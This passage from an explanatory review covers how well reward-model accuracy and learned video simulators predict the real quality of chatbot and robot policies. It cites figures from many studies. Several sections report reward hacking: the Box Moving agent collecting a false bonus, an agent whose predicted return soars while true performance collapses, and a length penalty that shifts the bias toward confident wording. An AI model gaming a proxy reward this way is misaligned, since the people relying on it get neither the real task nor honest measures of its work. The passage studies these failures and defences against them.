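so the scores determine q. If the third margin is 2, the result is 0 for every q and the scale remains unknown. In general, the scores determine q exactly when the margins are not themselves differences between fixed numbers assigned to the responses. Perfectly consistent margins are therefore no help.

The theorem assumes that the scores are known, but a dataset contains only choices and labels. Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses, which cannot determine q. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate the scale with a network that pools information across prompts, and they warn that this estimate may reflect task difficulty or model errors instead of annotator noise.

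The method still improved the trained chatbot. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the best version won 68% of comparisons against DPO on 400 test prompts and 65% on 800, with another reward model as the judge. This version also uses strength labels and corrects for response length, so these figures do not measure the benefit of estimating the prompt scale alone.

### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

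Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairs, they optimised a chatbot for the proxy and measured how much of the possible gain in true reward it achieved.

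Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, had a rank correlation of 0.753 with this share under best-of-n and 0.610 under PPO training. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. Wen and colleagues attribute the higher correlation under best-of-n to the method being more local and stable. Unlike PPO, best-of-n also depends only on how the reward model orders responses to the same prompt.

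Results by prompt type suggest that trade-offs play a part. Reward model accuracy on mathematics correlated with performance there at 0.610 under best-of-n, but only 0.145 under PPO. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, while PPO changes one network that answers them all, and Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt may influence one another during training.

Comparing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.642 to 0.671 under PPO. Measures based on score size did no better than measures based on ranks. A correlation calculated separately for each prompt could not detect the error in the three-prompt example because it ignores the scale of each prompt's scores.

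Later benchmarks have the same difficulty. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO produced similarly good chatbots from reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. Some top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the chatbot when the two had been built from different starting models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each wrong ranking by the harm it does to training, since some errors are harmless or even helpful. The weighted measures usually predicted performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

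### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Reward models often favour long responses, so developers subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with such a penalty. Its responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

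Length and confident wording are imperfect signs of quality, and the reward model had learned to favour both. Penalising one makes the other a relatively easier way to raise the score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric computed on a fixed set of test responses, including ranking accuracy, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set, because the difference may appear only in responses that the trained policy produces.

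Lamparth and colleagues found that none of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. Length is easy to measure, but finding out whether the new responses are better requires fresh judgments of them.

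## How well learned simulators rank real policies

In robotics, researchers can directly check whether a proxy ranks a finite list of policies as reality does, because they can measure each policy's success rate by running it many times on a robot. Such a check is rarely possible for chatbots. Real trials are slow, however. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials.

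Robotics groups would like to replace most trials on real robots with trials in a simulator. Some simulators are hand-built, and others are learned dynamics models, specifically video models that generate what the robot's cameras would show after each action. To test a simulator, a group runs the same policies in it and on real robots and compares the success rates. A policy's success rate is its value when the only reward is 1 for completing the task.

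### Three measures of agreement

Let R be a policy's success rate on the real robot and S its success rate in the simulator. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the points (R, S) follow a straight line:

r = Σ (R − R̄)(S − S̄) / √[Σ (R − R̄)² × Σ (S − S̄)²]

Here R̄ and S̄ are averages over the policies. The Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. For n policies without ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Both correlations run from −1 to 1.

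Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proposed a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. Each policy's score is the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or 0 if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these scores over all policies, so lower is better. If the simulator ties two policies, the gap counts only toward the score of the one that really performs worse.

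Here are four policies with made-up scores in two simulators:

| Policy | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pearson | | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Spearman | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0.05 | 0.15 |

For the first simulator, the Pearson correlation is 0.17/√(0.25 × 0.14), or 0.91. Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbours, so both have a Spearman correlation of 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. But the first swaps B and C, whose real success rates differ by 0.1, while the second swaps C and D, whose rates differ by 0.3. The MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.05 for the first and (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.15 for the second.

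Spearman correlation uses only ranks. Pearson correlation requires an interval scale for both simulated and real scores, so squaring the first simulator's scores lowers the correlation from 0.91 to 0.88 even though the order stays the same. MMRV uses only the order of the simulated scores, but it also uses the size of the gaps between real scores, which must therefore be in a fixed unit, as success rates are.

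An MMRV of 0 means that whenever the real trials rank one policy strictly above another, the simulator does too. Avoiding reversals is not enough, because a simulator that gave all four policies the same score would reverse no pair but have an MMRV of 0.35.

Li and colleagues criticise the Pearson correlation for penalising simulators that rank policies correctly when S is not a linear function of R. But linearity matters for mixtures of policies because, as with proxy rewards, a simulator ranks every mixture correctly only if S increases linearly with R, which means their Pearson correlation is exactly 1.

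### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of hand-made simulated scenes that imitate two common robot test setups. They ran six policies on tasks for one robot: three versions of a policy called RT-1, saved at different stages of training, and three others called RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base. Their published success rates give these results for three of the tasks:

| Task | Real trials per policy | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV |
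|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 75 | 0.976 | 0.77 | 0.031 |
| Move one object near another | 60 | 0.855 | 0.94 | 0.111 |
| Open or close a drawer | 54 | 0.915 | 0.94 | 0.055 |

The can task ranks last by Spearman correlation but first by the other two measures. The simulator reversed the order of the top three policies on that task, but those policies had 69, 68 and 64 real successes out of 75, so their true order is uncertain. On the second task it reversed only one pair. Octo-Base succeeded in 21 of 60 real trials and the least trained RT-1 in one, yet the simulator gave them success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. Chance can't plausibly explain the real gap, so the simulator ranked this pair wrongly, but the error lowers the Spearman correlation only slightly.

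SIMPLER still did far better than a proxy that needs no simulator, a policy's error in predicting the actions in recorded demonstrations. Averaged over the tasks, that error had an MMRV of 0.375 and a Pearson correlation of 0.308, against 0.056 and 0.924 for SIMPLER. *AutoEval* (2025), which automated trials on real robots, found that the prediction error was even negatively correlated with real performance. It also found that SIMPLER's reliability depends on the policy. For example, one policy did very poorly in simulation at putting an eggplant in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot.

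### The Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) replaces hand-built scenes with a version of the Veo video model trained further on robot data. The model receives an image of the scene and the robot's planned movements, then generates the views from four cameras. The policy uses these views to choose its next movements. People watch the eight-second videos and judge whether the robot succeeded.

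The team compared eight policies on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They then edited the scenes to add things the policies had not met in training, built the same scenes in reality and compared five of the policies. There were more than 1,600 real trials in all. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) collects the scores and calculates how much a user could lose by picking the policy that the simulator ranks first:

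| Scenes | Policies | Pearson | MMRV | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| New background | 5 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small new distractor | 5 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Large new distractor | 5 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| New object to handle | 5 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The last column follows from the definition of MMRV. Suppose the simulator ranks one policy first, but another policy's real success rate is higher by g. Both policies then have a violation of at least g, so the violations of all K policies add up to at least 2g. MMRV is the average of these violations, so g is at most K × MMRV/2. If the simulator ties several policies for first place, only the worse policy's violation is certain to count, so the bound doubles to K × MMRV.

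For the familiar scenes, a user who relies on the simulator loses at most 12 percentage points of measured success. The Pearson correlation gives a much weaker guarantee. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* puts the largest possible loss, given a correlation of 0.88 among eight policies, at somewhere between 70 and 94 points.

Agreement was worst for new objects. The team says this is because all the policies did badly on them and were therefore hard to tell apart. This can explain a low Pearson correlation, which is unstable when scores are close together. It only partly explains the MMRV, because an average of 0.15 requires at least one misranked pair of policies whose real scores differ by 15 points or more. The team also reports that the video model simulates contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere.

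### Results from 2026

More recent simulators have reached higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared their simulators' results with real-robot results for policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *BWM* (2026) used a hand-built simulator as the reference, so their results measure how well a learned simulator matches another simulator rather than a real robot.

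| Study | Policies | Reference | Pearson | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Real robots | 0.989 | Spearman 0.970 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real robots | 0.983 | MMRV 0.002 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | LIBERO simulator | 0.99 | Spearman 1.00 |
| *BWM* | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | 0.978 | n/a |

With eight policies and no ties, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a Spearman correlation of 0.976, so RoboWorld's 0.970 is close to a perfect order. Simulating all eight policies took 100 hours on a single high-end chip. The result depends partly on the judge that scores the generated videos, which in RoboWorld was the language model GPT-4o. According to *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, the Pearson correlation drops to 0.944 with Gemini as the judge, and to between 0.876 and 0.901 when the judges' scores are plain success rates. A judge that misreads a video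 adds a reward error to any dynamics errors from the simulator.

The test in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* covers 90 matched sessions per policy, but it is easier in one respect because the policy never has to respond to generated images. The simulator receives the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, then predicts what follows. A visual error therefore can't lead the policy into a mistake it wouldn't make in reality.

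Learned simulators vary widely in how well they agree with real results. *BWM* lists six that were tested on the same five policies, with Pearson correlations from 0.483 to 0.986. To find out what causes such differences, Ma and colleagues compared seven video models on eight kinds of task, with people rating 324,000 chained video segments. They found that realistic pictures mattered less than whether the video kept following the robot's actions over a long run.

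### Errors that fall unequally on policies

A simulator can get every success rate wrong and still rank policies correctly if its errors are similar for all of them. Success rates in Veo were lower than the real ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated rates slightly higher than the real ones and argues that a policy with a large lead in the simulator is still likely to be ahead in reality.

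Ranking reversals come from errors that affect some policies more than others. *PrimeSim* includes a weaker video model that underrates good policies most. The three best policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in the reference simulator, but 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% in the weaker model. Because the model underrated the best policy by 18.3 points and the other two by less than 13, it ranked the best policy below both, although its overall Pearson correlation was 0.91. A developer who relied on it to choose among the three would pick the 82% policy over the 85% one.

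Errors can also favour weak policies. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, describes generated videos in which a task succeeds although the real robot would have failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other simulators often showed failed grasps as successes. Policies that fail most gain most from such errors. Training DreamTrue's simulator to follow actions more faithfully reduced its average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again measured against a hand-built simulator.

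Generating predictions in fewer steps makes a video model faster, but it can also reverse the model's ranking of policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks from *WorldGym*, an earlier learned simulator. When the video models used only two steps per prediction, some ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, the opposite of the real order. The models still predicted which tasks were hard for a given policy about as well as they did with more steps.

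### Chance in the real trials

The ranking from real trials is also an estimate. Suppose two policies truly succeed 50% and 55% of the time, and each gets 80 independent trials, the number of scene and instruction combinations in the Veo study. The difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of about 8 points, so the worse policy scores higher about one time in four. Reducing that risk to one in 20 would take about 540 trials per policy.

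If eight policies have true success rates of 30%, 35% and so on up to 65%, then testing each one 80 times will put two or three of the 28 pairs in the wrong order on average. A simulator that gave the exact true rates would appear to misrank those pairs. Starting every policy from the same positions, as several of these studies do, removes some but not all of the noise.

Testing few policies with few trials can also make a poor simulator look good. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies on three tasks, with five real trials for each policy and task. If each trial either succeeded or failed, a policy with a true success rate of 40% would beat one with 60% in 17% of such comparisons and tie in another 20%. A random ranking of three policies is entirely correct one time in six, compared with one time in 40,320 for eight policies.

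MMRV handles noise better than Spearman does, because chance mostly swaps policies that perform similarly, and MMRV gives those swaps little weight. But it doesn't remove the noise, and a result such as 0.002 from six policies is reported more precisely than the trials justify. Repeating the real trials would give a standard for comparison, because we can't expect a simulator to agree with the first round much better than a second round does.

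### Choosing a policy and training one

A good result justifies trusting the simulator's ranking of the tested policies on the tested tasks. That ranking is of little use by itself, because the group already has real results for those policies. In practice, people use the simulator for something slightly new, such as a later version of the same policy or an altered scene.

A simulator can predict how policies will respond to changed conditions. In SIMPLER, Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colour and texture of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X was not. Li and colleagues tested this prediction by covering the real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base's performance again suffered more than RT-1-X's. With Veo, agreement between simulated and real results held up when only the background was new, but it was clearly weaker with large distractors and new objects.

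A crude simulator is enough to compare candidates that differ clearly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses one to protect an agent from a faulty reward. In the paper's Box Moving environment, the agent should push a box upward, but it can repeatedly collect a false bonus from one cell by moving the box down. The agent first learns in a version without the bonus.

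When a later experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current reward estimates. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

Opryshko and colleagues first ran the copies in the true environment, then replaced it with a small neural network trained on just 50 episodes of random behaviour. The agent still avoided the false bonus and did as well as one trained on the true reward. The network only had to rank the copy that chased the bonus below the other, and many of its errors cancelled out because both copies ran in it. The copies also learned from recorded experience, so neither had trained to score well in the network. The network was tested in only one small gridworld,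 as the other six environments used the true dynamics for these comparisons.

Training a new policy inside a simulator is a harder test than ranking existing ones, because training favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors and soon moves beyond the policies on which anyone checked it. The theorem on dynamics models implies that there are then almost always pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Correlations measured on finished policies can't show how often training finds such pairs.

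Opryshko and colleagues ran a related test with a learned reward instead of learned dynamics. They froze the reward model after its initial training and let the agent optimise against it without the check. In five of seven environments, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. In another, where a supervisor is sometimes absent, true performance collapsed, and nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

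Li and colleagues cite work on robot navigation by Kadian and colleagues, which noted that policies trained in simulation may exploit its imperfections. The direct test is to validate a simulator on a set of policies, train a new policy inside it, and then run the new policy and the others on the real robot. If the simulator ranks the new policy first but another policy does best in the real trials, the gap between their real success rates shows how much performance is lost by trusting the earlier correlation.
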